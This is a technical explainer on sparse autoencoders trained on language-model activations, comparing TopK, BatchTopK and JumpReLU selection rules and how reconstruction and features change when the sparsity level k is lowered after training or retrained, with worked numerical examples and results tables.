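# Sparse autoencoders at different sparsity levels: selection rules, retraining, and which features survive

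## Sparse autoencoders and the two ways of changing their sparsity

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. It approximates each internal state of the larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Whoever trains the autoencoder chooses how many directions to use, and this choice affects both how closely the sum matches the original state and what the individual directions represent.

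### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. After each of its layers, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, which represents what it has computed so far about that token and its context. The vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. It can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

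Reading the numbers one at a time rarely helps, because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the alternative that most later work assumes, which is that a network represents properties of its input, called features, as directions in the activation space. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as though gender had a direction. The structure of networks also gives a reason to expect this. Most of the computation in a layer consists of weighted sums, so the next layer can pick out a property stored along a direction in a single step, whereas a property stored in a more tangled form would take several.

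On this view, an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), the activation at the token "Canada" might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Some interpretable features are known exceptions, with a more complicated geometry than a single line (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026).

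A space of 768 dimensions fits only 768 directions at right angles to one another, which seems far too few for everything a language model represents. If the directions only have to be nearly at right angles, the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. But the features then interfere with one another. When one is active, those whose directions overlap with it appear slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues call storing more features than dimensions "superposition", and they observed it in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

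Features can be recovered from their sum if few of them are active at once. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours. Red, green and blue are three arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart. A dark red, with red at strength 1/3 and nothing else, lands on the same point as a salmon pink with red at full strength and green and blue at 2/3 each, so the point doesn't determine the colour. If at most two of the three colours can be active, only the dark red is possible. Any method that recovers features from a space with fewer dimensions than features therefore needs some assumption about how many are active at once.

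The features of a trained language model are usually unknown, as Shi, Li and colleagues stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), so researchers have to estimate them from activations or weights. Sparse autoencoders are one of the standard tools for doing this.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $d$ numbers. The autoencoder has $h$ hidden units, usually many more than $d$, and computes

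$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ compares the input with $h$ patterns and produces a score for each, called the pre-activation. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining value $z_i$ by the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a direction in the model's activation space, and adds the results to a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. The sum is the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the matrices and biases over many millions of activations to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$.

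A *latent* is one of the $h$ hidden units together with its encoder weights and its decoder direction. The *dictionary* is the full set of decoder directions. A *feature* is a property that the language model itself represents, and a latent may capture one feature, several, or none. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso distinguish latents from features in this way, but much of the earlier literature calls both "features", which makes it easy to assume, without showing it, that latents correspond to features. *L0* is the number of latents with a non-zero value on a given input, usually averaged over many inputs. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders with 65,536 latents for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, and lets between 32 and 128 latents fire on a token.

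Training an autoencoder only to reconstruct its input would not make its latents interpretable. With more than twice as many latents as input dimensions, it could assign one latent to the positive half and one to the negative half of each coordinate axis. It would then copy its input perfectly, but the latents would be as hard to interpret as the input. The limit on how many latents may fire prevents this.

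### Ways of setting the sparsity

The oldest method in this literature takes $\sigma$ to be the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero, and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The sum is the L1 norm of the latent values, since none of them is negative, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets its weight in the loss. Penalising L0 directly would be preferable, but a count stays flat under small changes of the weights and then jumps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The L1 norm has a slope, but it penalises large values as well as numerous ones, which makes the latent values too small, an effect called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example, in which a single feature is present with strength 1 and the latent's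 direction is exactly right. The loss for a latent value $z$ is $(1 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$ the latent value is one half, although a value of 1 would give a perfect reconstruction. The autoencoder can also lower the L1 penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking the encoder's outputs and growing the decoder's columns to compensate. Holding every decoder column at length 1 prevents this.

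Shrinkage also occurs in real autoencoders. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) froze the choice of active latents on each input and then searched for the values that would reconstruct the input best. In autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, these values were larger on average than the original ones, as expected if the penalty had shrunk the originals. In autoencoders trained without L1, the corrections were smaller and were not consistently upward or downward.

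The problem arises because one mechanism determines both whether a latent is active and how strongly. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) separates the two with JumpReLU, which gives each latent $i$ its own learned threshold $\theta_i$. A pre-activation above $\theta_i$ passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is high when its feature is present and slightly above zero when the feature is absent. ReLU would let the small false activations through. Lowering the encoder bias would remove them, but it would also reduce the true activations by the same amount. The threshold removes the false activations without changing the true ones.

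JumpReLU training penalises L0 directly, even though L0 is a count that stays flat and then jumps as the threshold $\theta_i$ moves. The loss on any single input does not respond to a small enough change in $\theta_i$, but the average loss over the whole data does, because raising the threshold excludes the few inputs whose pre-activations lie just above it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this effect from the inputs that fall within a narrow window around the threshold. Training then raises $\theta_i$ if activations near the threshold improve the reconstruction by less than the penalty $\lambda$ they incur, and lowers it if they improve it by more. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public collection of autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, uses this design.

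A third approach drops the penalty and fixes the number of active latents. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013), Makhzani and Frey kept the $k$ largest hidden values on each input and set the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues applied this rule, which they call TopK, to language models as large as GPT-4. The training loss is then the reconstruction error alone, so nothing pushes the surviving values towards zero, and L0 equals $k$. The drawback is that every token gets exactly $k$ latents, however much information it carries. Gao and colleagues concede that this is probably not optimal. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead fixes the total across a batch of inputs, so the number of latents can vary from one input to the next.

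The fixed count has a practical advantage for studying sparsity. With L1 or JumpReLU, the experimenter chooses $\lambda$ and learns the resulting L0 only after training, or adjusts toward a target L0 during training. The training code for *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite built on synthetic data, includes an automatic tuner that steers such autoencoders to a requested L0. With TopK, the experimenter sets the number directly. Most experiments on changing the sparsity therefore use TopK or a close relative, and they distinguish the *training k*, used while the weights are learned, from the *inference k*, used when the finished autoencoder is run.

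### Measuring the error

Mean squared error averages the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ over many inputs. Its raw size depends on the scale of the activations, so papers usually divide it by a baseline. Gao and colleagues divide by the error of always predicting the average activation. Balagansky and colleagues use what amounts to the same idea, the fraction of variance unexplained:

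$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x - \hat{x})}{\operatorname{Var}(x)}.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for a constant guess. Their TopK autoencoder with $k = 64$ has an FVU of about 0.14 on Gemma 2 2B's twelfth layer, which means it explains about 86 percent of the variance.

Variance weights every direction in the space equally, but some directions may matter more to the language model than others. A second measure is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activation and the remaining layers run on it. This is usually measured with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Some papers report the increase in cross-entropy directly, while others convert it to "loss recovered", a scale on which the unmodified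 model scores 100 percent and a model with the activation replaced by zeros scores 0 percent.

Almost any reconstruction looks good on that scale, because it is compared with replacing the activation by zeros, which severely damages the model. The largest autoencoder of Gao and colleagues, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, recovers 98.2 percent of the loss, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicts text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The choice of metric matters even more when $k$ changes. Gao and colleagues found that squared error and prediction loss track each other closely across autoencoders of different sizes at the same L0, but that this relation can break when one changes $k$ after training.

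Neither number measures whether the latents are meaningful. An autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation with $k = 1$ by storing a separate direction for each possible input, without finding any structure in the activations.

### Dead latents

Training updates a latent's weights only through the inputs on which it fires. If other latents outrank it on every input, its weights stay fixed while the rest of the dictionary improves, and it becomes less and less likely to fire again. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has not fired for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90 percent of latents die, and they cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive.

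Their main remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the ordinary reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$. For each input, the training procedure uses only the dead latents with the highest pre-activations, typically 512 of them, to produce an estimate $\hat{e}$ of this error. It then adds $\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$ to the loss with a small weight, typically 1/32. This gives the dead latents a gradient again, which moves them towards whatever the live latents fail to reconstruct. Together with initializing the encoder weights parallel to the decoder directions, this reduced the share of dead latents in the 16-million-latent autoencoder to 7 percent, for about 10 percent more computation.

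The auxiliary loss does not always keep every latent in use when $k$ is small. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports autoencoders trained with the same loss on a weather-forecasting network, at $k$ from 16 to 256. Some of the sparser ones never brought all their latents into use. The training $k$ therefore already influences how much of a dictionary is alive before anyone modifies the trained autoencoder.

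### Lowering k and training again

"Changing the sparsity" of an autoencoder can mean two different operations, and the same plot of error against L0 can show the results of both.

Lowering $k$ at inference makes a trained autoencoder sparser. Gao and colleagues did this by replacing the activation function after training with a TopK of a different size. The weights and pre-activations stay the same, so the latents that fire at the smaller $k$ are the strongest of those that fired before. Suppose that at "Canada" the latents for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" have values 5, 3, 2 and 1, that their directions are orthogonal and have length 1, and that they reconstruct the input exactly. Lowering $k$ from 4 to 2 removes the last two latents and leaves a squared error of 4 + 1 = 5, out of the input's squared length of 39.

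The other operation is to train a new autoencoder at the lower $k$. The new encoder can rank its latents in a different order, and the new decoder can learn different directions, which are trained to reconstruct the input as accurately as possible from two latents per token. Latent 4,017 in the old dictionary has no particular connection with latent 4,017 in the new one.

Each operation needs its own test of what survives. After lowering the inference $k$, one runs the autoencoder over a large text sample and counts how often each latent still fires. Balagansky and colleagues call a latent "almost dead" if it fires on fewer than 1 token in 100,000. A latent passes the test of *latent survival* if its firing frequency stays above a stated threshold such as this one. The test does not need to check the latent's direction, because lowering $k$ leaves it unchanged. The auxiliary loss cannot revive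 latents that stop firing at this stage, because training is over.

The number of latents that fire after retraining does not indicate whether the old directions are still there. Checking this requires comparing the two dictionaries, typically by taking a decoder direction from one and finding the direction in the other with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A close match counts as *feature survival*, though the threshold for "close" is a convention. Even two training runs at the same $k$ may not match perfectly, so the comparison needs a baseline.

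A latent can pass one test and fail the other. In the "Canada" example, the "noun" latent might stop firing at $k = 2$ on almost every token in the sample and so fail latent survival, while an autoencoder trained from the start at $k = 2$ still contains a nearly identical direction, with encoder weights that let it fire on some tokens. The "country" latent may still fire as strongly as ever in the old autoencoder but have no close match in the new one, which may have blended part of "North America" into its "country" direction because the two occur together so often that one latent can represent both.

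Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set up this contrast in synthetic data. They had chosen the features, so they knew the true L0, the average number of features active per input. They built one autoencoder whose dictionary held exactly those features and lowered its L0 without changing its weights, then trained new autoencoders at the same low L0 values. The fixed autoencoder's directions all stayed correct, but it reconstructed the data worse than the new ones did. At the lowest L0 values, the new autoencoders' directions bore little resemblance to any of the true features.

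## How TopK and BatchTopK choose the active latents

TopK and BatchTopK use the same encoder and decoder. They differ only in the step between encoding and decoding, which ranks the latents to decide which stay active. TopK ranks each token's latents separately, while BatchTopK ranks the latents of all tokens in a batch together.

### Ranking within one token

TopK keeps the $k$ largest of a token's $h$ pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU, so no kept value is negative. The ReLU made no visible difference to their training curves, because the $k$ largest pre-activations are almost always positive unless $k$ is very large.

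TopK's cut-off is the $k$-th largest pre-activation on each token, so it varies between tokens. A latent with a pre-activation of 3 stays active if fewer than $k$ others exceed 3 on that token, and drops out if $k$ or more do. Multiplying all of a token's pre-activations by ten would not change which latents TopK selects. The encoder therefore has to rank the latents correctly within each token, but its pre-activations need not be comparable across tokens.

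### Ranking across a batch

During training, BatchTopK puts all $n \times h$ pre-activations for a batch of $n$ tokens into one list, keeps the $n \times k$ largest and sets the others to zero. Bussmann and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens. With 12,288 latents and $k = 32$, the list has about 50 million entries, and BatchTopK keeps 131,072 of them, or 1 in 384.

In an example batch of two tokens with $k = 2$, token A has pre-activations 5, 4, 3 and 0.5, and token B has 2, 1, 0.4 and 0.2. TopK keeps the two largest for each token. BatchTopK keeps the four largest across the batch, which are 5, 4, 3 and 2, so A gets three latents and B gets one. If the decoder directions are orthogonal unit vectors, and all four latents together would reconstruct each token exactly, then a token's squared error is the sum of the squares of its dropped values.

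| Rule | A keeps | B keeps | Error of A | Error of B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 5, 4 | 2, 1 | 9.25 | 0.20 | 9.45 |
| BatchTopK | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.45 |

BatchTopK drops a value of 1 on token B to keep a value of 3 on token A, which lowers the total error by 9 − 1 = 8. Under these assumptions, the total error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values, so no other choice of four active latents across the tokens gives a lower error. In a real dictionary the directions overlap, so keeping the largest values is not guaranteed to minimize the error.

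BatchTopK reduces the total error, but B's error rises from 4 to 23 percent of its squared length, while A's falls from 18 percent to less than 1. BatchTopK compares activations across tokens without adjusting for vector length, so a token with a longer activation vector tends to receive more latents even if it contains no more features than its neighbours. Gao and colleagues scale every input to length 1 before encoding it. They did this for TopK, where it has little effect on which latents are selected, but under BatchTopK it would stop tokens from receiving more latents just because their vectors are longer.

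With BatchTopK, $k$ can be a fraction because only the batch total has to be a whole number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this to train toy autoencoders at an L0 of 1.8 on data with a true L0 of 2. At that L0, a batch of 500 inputs has 900 active latents. With TopK, the nearest options would have been an L0 of 1 or 2.

Neither rule controls how often each individual latent fires. The average firing frequency across latents is always $k/h$, but one latent may fire on a tenth of all tokens and another on none. *MetaSAEs* (2026) compares two BatchTopK autoencoders trained at an L0 of 64 and points out that their mean firing rates had to be identical, so only the spread around the mean could show a difference.

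### From the batch to a fixed threshold

Because BatchTopK ranks pre-activations across all the tokens in a batch, the latents a token keeps depend on the other tokens. Suppose token A is in a batch with token C, whose pre-activations are 7, 6, 4.5 and 1. The four largest values are now 7, 6, 5 and 4.5, so A keeps one latent instead of three, even though its own pre-activations haven't changed. This does little harm during training, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to know which latents are active on a given sentence. *MetaSAEs* faced this problem when counting how often pairs of latents fire on the same token, because the counts would have depended on how the tokens were grouped into batches.

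Bussmann and colleagues therefore drop the batch ranking at inference and use a single threshold $\theta$. They run the trained autoencoder on a number of batches, note the smallest value that survives in each one, and average these minima:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X}\big[\min\{z_{ij}(X) : z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\big].$$

Here $X$ is a batch and $z_{ij}$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$ after the selection. At inference, a latent is active whenever its pre-activation exceeds $\theta$, regardless of the other tokens.

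In the example, the smallest value kept is 2 in the batch of A and B and 4.5 in the batch of A and C, so $\theta$ is 3.25. A keeps 5 and 4. B keeps nothing, so its reconstruction is just the constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. Batches of two tokens exaggerate the effect because the minimum varies so much between them. In a batch of 4,096 varied tokens, the smallest value kept is close to the value that 1 in 384 pre-activations exceed, which varies much less between batches.

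Once the threshold is in place, the average L0 is only approximately $k$, and only on text similar to the text used to estimate the threshold. The difference can be very small. *Mind the Tail* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to an image model, reports an average of 16.04 active latents for BatchTopK with $k = 16$ and 32.12 with $k = 32$, where TopK gives exactly 16 and 32.

Other groups estimate the threshold differently. Balagansky and colleagues choose it so that the expected number of active latents equals $k$, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives it from statistics of the top-$k$ selection gathered during training. *MetaSAEs* gives each latent its own threshold, set using 5 million tokens so that the latent fires as often as it did under the batch ranking. A single threshold is fitted only to the overall firing rate.

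### Thresholds with and without a gradient

A BatchTopK autoencoder with a threshold has the same form as a JumpReLU autoencoder, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the last step of BatchTopK training as a conversion into one. But JumpReLU uses gradients to learn a separate threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent along with the weights, while BatchTopK computes a single $\theta$ for the whole dictionary after the weights are final. The training loss doesn't depend on this $\theta$, so it receives no gradient.

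In the version of JumpReLU training that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, the derivative of a latent's output with respect to its threshold is

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial \theta_i} = \begin{cases} -\theta_i/\varepsilon & \text{if the pre-activation lies within } \varepsilon/2 \text{ of } \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the threshold rises past a pre-activation, the output drops from about $\theta_i$ to zero. The formula spreads this drop evenly over a window of width $\varepsilon$. Bussmann and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 for the JumpReLU autoencoders in their comparison, so only a few inputs move the threshold at any step, each by a relatively large amount.

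Separate thresholds help when latents differ in scale. Suppose one latent has activations around 1 when its feature is present, while another reaches 2 when its feature is absent. Thresholds of 0.5 and 2.5 would suit them, but a common threshold of 1.5 would turn off the first latent and let the second activate without its feature. A BatchTopK encoder can compensate by raising the first latent's pre-activations, through its weights or its bias, but the decoder then receives the raised values too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is part of why JumpReLU does better than BatchTopK at high L0.

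JumpReLU's L0 can drift from its target. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added random noise to the pre-activations during training and penalised JumpReLU for any deviation from a target L0 of 256. At the two noisiest settings, L0 fell to 122 and 203 because the noise pushed pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. At another setting, L0 overshot the target by 30 percent. Drift also distorts comparisons of reconstruction, since an autoencoder with 122 active latents will reconstruct worse than one with 270, almost regardless of which latents are active. TopK and BatchTopK kept L0 at the target throughout, because ranking fixes the number of active latents however noisy the values are.

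### The 2024 comparison

Bussmann and colleagues compared BatchTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained every autoencoder on a billion tokens of web text. The dictionaries for GPT-2 had between 3,072 and 24,576 latents, and those for Gemma had 16,384. They set $k$ to 16, 32 or 64 for TopK and BatchTopK, and tuned JumpReLU's penalty coefficient to bring L0 close to the same values. Because that match could only be approximate, sparsity is less well controlled in the comparison with JumpReLU than in the one with TopK.

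BatchTopK reconstructed the activations better than TopK on both models at all three values of $k$. With $k$ fixed at 32 on GPT-2, BatchTopK had lower squared error and increased the language model's prediction loss less than TopK did across most of the range of dictionary sizes.

On GPT-2, BatchTopK had lower squared error than JumpReLU, and its reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less. On Gemma, BatchTopK had lower squared error at every $k$ but harmed predictions less only at $k = 16$. JumpReLU harmed them less at $k = 32$ and $k = 64$, so at least some of what BatchTopK reconstructed more accurately made little difference to Gemma's predictions.

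Bussmann and colleagues also found that the BatchTopK autoencoder activated a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. A cluster of very low counts came from the marker that Gemma or GPT-2 receives at the start of every text, which is always the same and so carries no information about the text that follows. TopK would have activated its full fixed number of latents on that marker. This is good evidence that a fixed count wastes latents on at least one kind of token, but weaker evidence that the counts on other tokens follow the number of features present, since those counts also depend on the size of the activations. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability, but expected BatchTopK latents to be about as interpretable as TopK latents because the two designs are so similar.

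### Swapping the rule on a trained autoencoder

Because the two rules share an architecture, an autoencoder trained with one can be run with the other. Balagansky and colleagues did this on Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders trained at $k = 64$ and keeping the average L0 at 64 throughout. Replacing TopK with a fixed threshold lowered the TopK autoencoder's explained variance from 0.8577 to 0.8511, which raises the unexplained part by about 5 percent. The BatchTopK autoencoder's explained variance was 0.0013 higher with the threshold than with a per-token TopK. Balagansky and colleagues regard neither change as significant.

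In the two-token example, a threshold was a clear improvement because it let the number of latents vary, but the example assumed that the values of A and B were on the same scale. TopK training never compares values across tokens, so a single threshold may remove too many latents on some tokens and too few on others. It also gives some tokens more than 64 latents, and TopK autoencoders perform poorly with more latents than they had in training. The measurements of Gao and colleagues fit this explanation of the TopK result. When they replaced TopK with a threshold after training, the error was the same as with TopK as long as L0 stayed below its training value, and worse above it.

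BatchTopK training compares values across tokens, so applying the threshold to a BatchTopK model changes little. At the same average L0, letting the number of active latents per token vary at inference added only about a tenth of a percentage point to the explained variance. If BatchTopK's advantage over TopK is larger than that, most of it must come from the weights it learns during training.

### Comparisons since then

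Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs for *SAEBench*, the largest later comparison on language models. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents, BatchTopK had the highest loss recovered at L0 values below 100, followed by TopK and then JumpReLU. Most of the differences disappeared at L0 values between 100 and 500. This is roughly what one would expect if BatchTopK's advantage comes from using more latents on some tokens and fewer on others, because when more latents are active, the activations near the cutoff are smaller and the choice of which to keep affects reconstruction less.

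Their ranking of BatchTopK above JumpReLU conflicts with the 2024 results at 32 and 64 active latents, although both groups studied the same layer of the same model and measured prediction loss. Dictionary size probably doesn't explain the difference, since Karvonen and colleagues saw similar trends in smaller dictionaries. The two groups may have trained their JumpReLU autoencoders differently.

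The difference in error between TopK and BatchTopK can be small. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) reports normalised squared errors on Gemma 2 2B of 0.155 for TopK and 0.152 for BatchTopK on simple stories, 0.144 and 0.139 on web text, and 0.154 and 0.149 on code. A ReLU autoencoder had errors of 0.19 to 0.20 on the same texts.

Lubana and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that either rule distributes latents well. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, and found that it rose steadily over the course of a text, as though later tokens carried more information about what came before. TopK cannot adapt to this rise because it gives every token the same number of latents. BatchTopK can give later tokens more latents if their pre-activations are larger, but it applies the same cut-off at every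 position. Lubana and colleagues argue that standard sparse autoencoders in general assume that sparsity stays constant throughout a text.

One comparison on synthetic data reverses the order. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran several designs on the *SynthSAEBench* test data, where the true features are known. It measured explained variance and feature recovery, which is the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest learned directions.

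| Design | Explained variance, $k = 20$ | Explained variance, $k = 100$ | Feature recovery, $k = 20$ | Feature recovery, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.947 | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.891 | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.889 | 0.441 | 0.499 |

TopK leads on every measure. Its lead over BatchTopK in explained variance is several times larger than any lead BatchTopK has over TopK on Gemma. *SynthSAEBench* can't confirm or refute this, because its experiments left out plain TopK. It found BatchTopK and JumpReLU about equal, which agrees with the table at $k = 100$ but less well at $k = 20$. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* carried its training settings over from experiments on other synthetic data, so TopK's lead may reflect both the ranking rule and settings that happened to suit TopK.

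## Reconstruction when k is changed after training

Most of the TopK and BatchTopK comparisons above ran each autoencoder near its training L0. Using a $k$ at inference that is much lower or higher than in training can raise the error considerably.

Gao and colleagues tested whether TopK autoencoders learn a *progressive code*, a term from signal transmission. A receiver of such a code can build a rough version of the signal from the part that has already arrived, and every further part improves it. For an autoencoder, the parts are the active latents, in order of activation size with the strongest first. Let $z_{(i)}$ be the $i$-th largest latent value on a token and $d_{(i)}$ the decoder direction of that latent. The reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents is then

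$$\hat{x}_j = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{j} z_{(i)}\, d_{(i)}.$$

The code is progressive over a range of $j$ if the average error $\|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2$ keeps falling throughout that range.

### Error at different values of inference k

Gao and colleagues measured the squared error of trained autoencoders at many values of the inference $k$. For an autoencoder trained with TopK, the error fell until $k$ was slightly above its training value, then rose, and was substantially worse at large $k$. They interpret this as a kind of overfitting to the training $k$. Setting $k$ too high also worsened the language model's prediction loss, but less than it worsened the squared error, so part of the added error must lie in directions that matter little for predicting the next token.

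They cite Makhzani and Frey for the small improvement just above the training $k$. The closest passage in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* is about classification. The paper's classifiers did slightly better when given somewhat more than $k$ hidden values per image, with the exact number chosen on validation data. This offers only loose support, because classification performance is a different measure from reconstruction error.

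*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports the same curve for a small language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The autoencoders read the activations halfway through its four layers and had a training L0 of 100. The TopK autoencoder's error fell until the inference $k$ reached 100 and then rose sharply. TopK autoencoders for DINOv2, an image model, also got worse above their training $k$. The rise therefore doesn't depend on one language model or on OpenAI's training code.

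In both studies, by contrast, the error of ReLU autoencoders fell as the inference $k$ grew and then levelled off. Once the sum includes every latent with a positive value, increasing $k$ further doesn't change it.

### Below the training k

Balagansky and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at $k$ = 32, 64 and 128, each on a billion tokens of web text. They then ran every autoencoder at many values of L0 between 16 and 512 and compared them at the same inference $k$. When run below its training $k$, an autoencoder of either type left more variance unexplained than one trained at the lower value. For instance, the autoencoder trained at 128 did worse with 32 latents than the one trained at 32.

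This is compatible with a progressive code. A code is progressive if the autoencoder reconstructs better with each added latent, for example with 33 than with 32. We can't infer from this how well another autoencoder would reconstruct with 32.

Lowering $k$ increases error even if the autoencoder is retrained. Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 activations at different sizes and values of $k$, then fitted a formula to their errors. For 131,072 latents, the formula gives a normalised squared error of about 0.34 at $k = 128$ and 0.42 at $k = 32$. Lowering $k$ on a finished autoencoder without retraining causes a similar increase, plus a further one because the weights are suited to a different $k$.

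### Only the full sum is trained

The further increase follows from the TopK loss, which for one token is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}_k\|_2^2.$$

The only reconstruction in the training loss is $\hat{x}_k$, the sum of all $k$ terms, so training doesn't directly optimize the partial sums $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_{k-1}$ for accuracy.

Suppose an autoencoder trained at $k = 2$ has the decoder directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the input is $(1.6, 0)$. If each latent has a value of 1, the second coordinates cancel and the sum reconstructs the input exactly. Lowering $k$ to 1 at inference leaves only one latent, say the first. The reconstruction is then $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the error vector is $(0.8, -0.6)$. Its squared length is 1.0, which is 39 percent of the input's squared length of 2.56. An autoencoder trained at $k = 1$ on many inputs like this one could learn the direction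 $(1, 0)$ and reconstruct them without error.

The squared error of the first autoencoder is 2.56 with no latents, 1.0 with one and 0 with two. The error falls with each added latent, so the code is progressive, but the dedicated autoencoder is far better at $k = 1$.

Adjusting the latent values would barely reduce the error. The best value for a single latent with direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ is $1.6 \times 0.8 = 1.28$, which still leaves a squared error of 0.92. Nearly all of the error comes from the direction, and changing that requires retraining.

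At $k = 2$, a dictionary containing $(1, 0)$ would also reconstruct this input perfectly, with the second latent close to zero, so the loss on this input doesn't favor either dictionary. The loss on other inputs can. If $(0.8, 0.6)$ sometimes occurs without $(0.8, -0.6)$, the pair of directions can represent every case, while $(1, 0)$ alone can't. A dictionary that reconstructs poorly at a lower $k$ may therefore describe the data well but need more latents to do so.

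Balagansky and colleagues measured how much of Gemma 2 2B's activations the strongest latents leave unexplained. They ran a TopK autoencoder trained at $k = 128$ with only its one or two strongest latents per token, and compared it with an autoencoder whose training loss also included the error of reconstructions from fewer latents.

| Latents used per token | Explained variance, loss on the full sum only | Explained variance, loss on shorter sums too |
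|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.457 |
| 2 | 0.442 | 0.542 |

One latent of the second autoencoder explains more than two latents of the first. Adding the second latent helps both by a similar amount, 0.092 and 0.085, so the gap is already present when only the strongest latent is used. This would be expected if training on the full sum leaves the strongest direction dependent on later terms to correct it. Balagansky and colleagues attach a spread of about ±0.09 to each figure but don't explain whether it describes variation between tokens or uncertainty about the average. If it describes uncertainty about the average, the difference would be much less secure.

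### Overlap between the directions used on a token

In the example, the two directions have a cosine similarity of $0.8 \times 0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.28$. Such overlap makes it more costly to remove several latents at once. If all $k$ latents together reconstruct a token exactly and the directions have length 1, the error with only the $j$ strongest is

$$\|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2 = \sum_{i>j} z_{(i)}^2 + 2\sum_{j<i<l} z_{(i)}\, z_{(l)}\; d_{(i)} \cdot d_{(l)}.$$

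The second sum is zero when the directions are orthogonal, so the error is the sum of the squares of the dropped values, as in the "Canada" example. If the directions point partly the same way, the second sum is positive and the error is larger. In the two-direction example, dropping both latents leaves an error of $1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.28 = 2.56$, compared with 2 for orthogonal directions.

Small overlaps can add up because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of latents. Lowering $k$ from 128 to 32 removes 96 latents. If each had a value of 1 and the average similarity between them were 0.01, their squared values would contribute 96 to the error and their overlaps another 91.

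Balagansky and colleagues ranked the latents on each token by strength and measured the similarity between the directions of consecutive latents, down to the 128th. In the TopK autoencoder, weaker latents were more similar to their neighbours in the ranking than stronger ones were. The pattern was reversed in the autoencoder that they trained on shorter sums as well.

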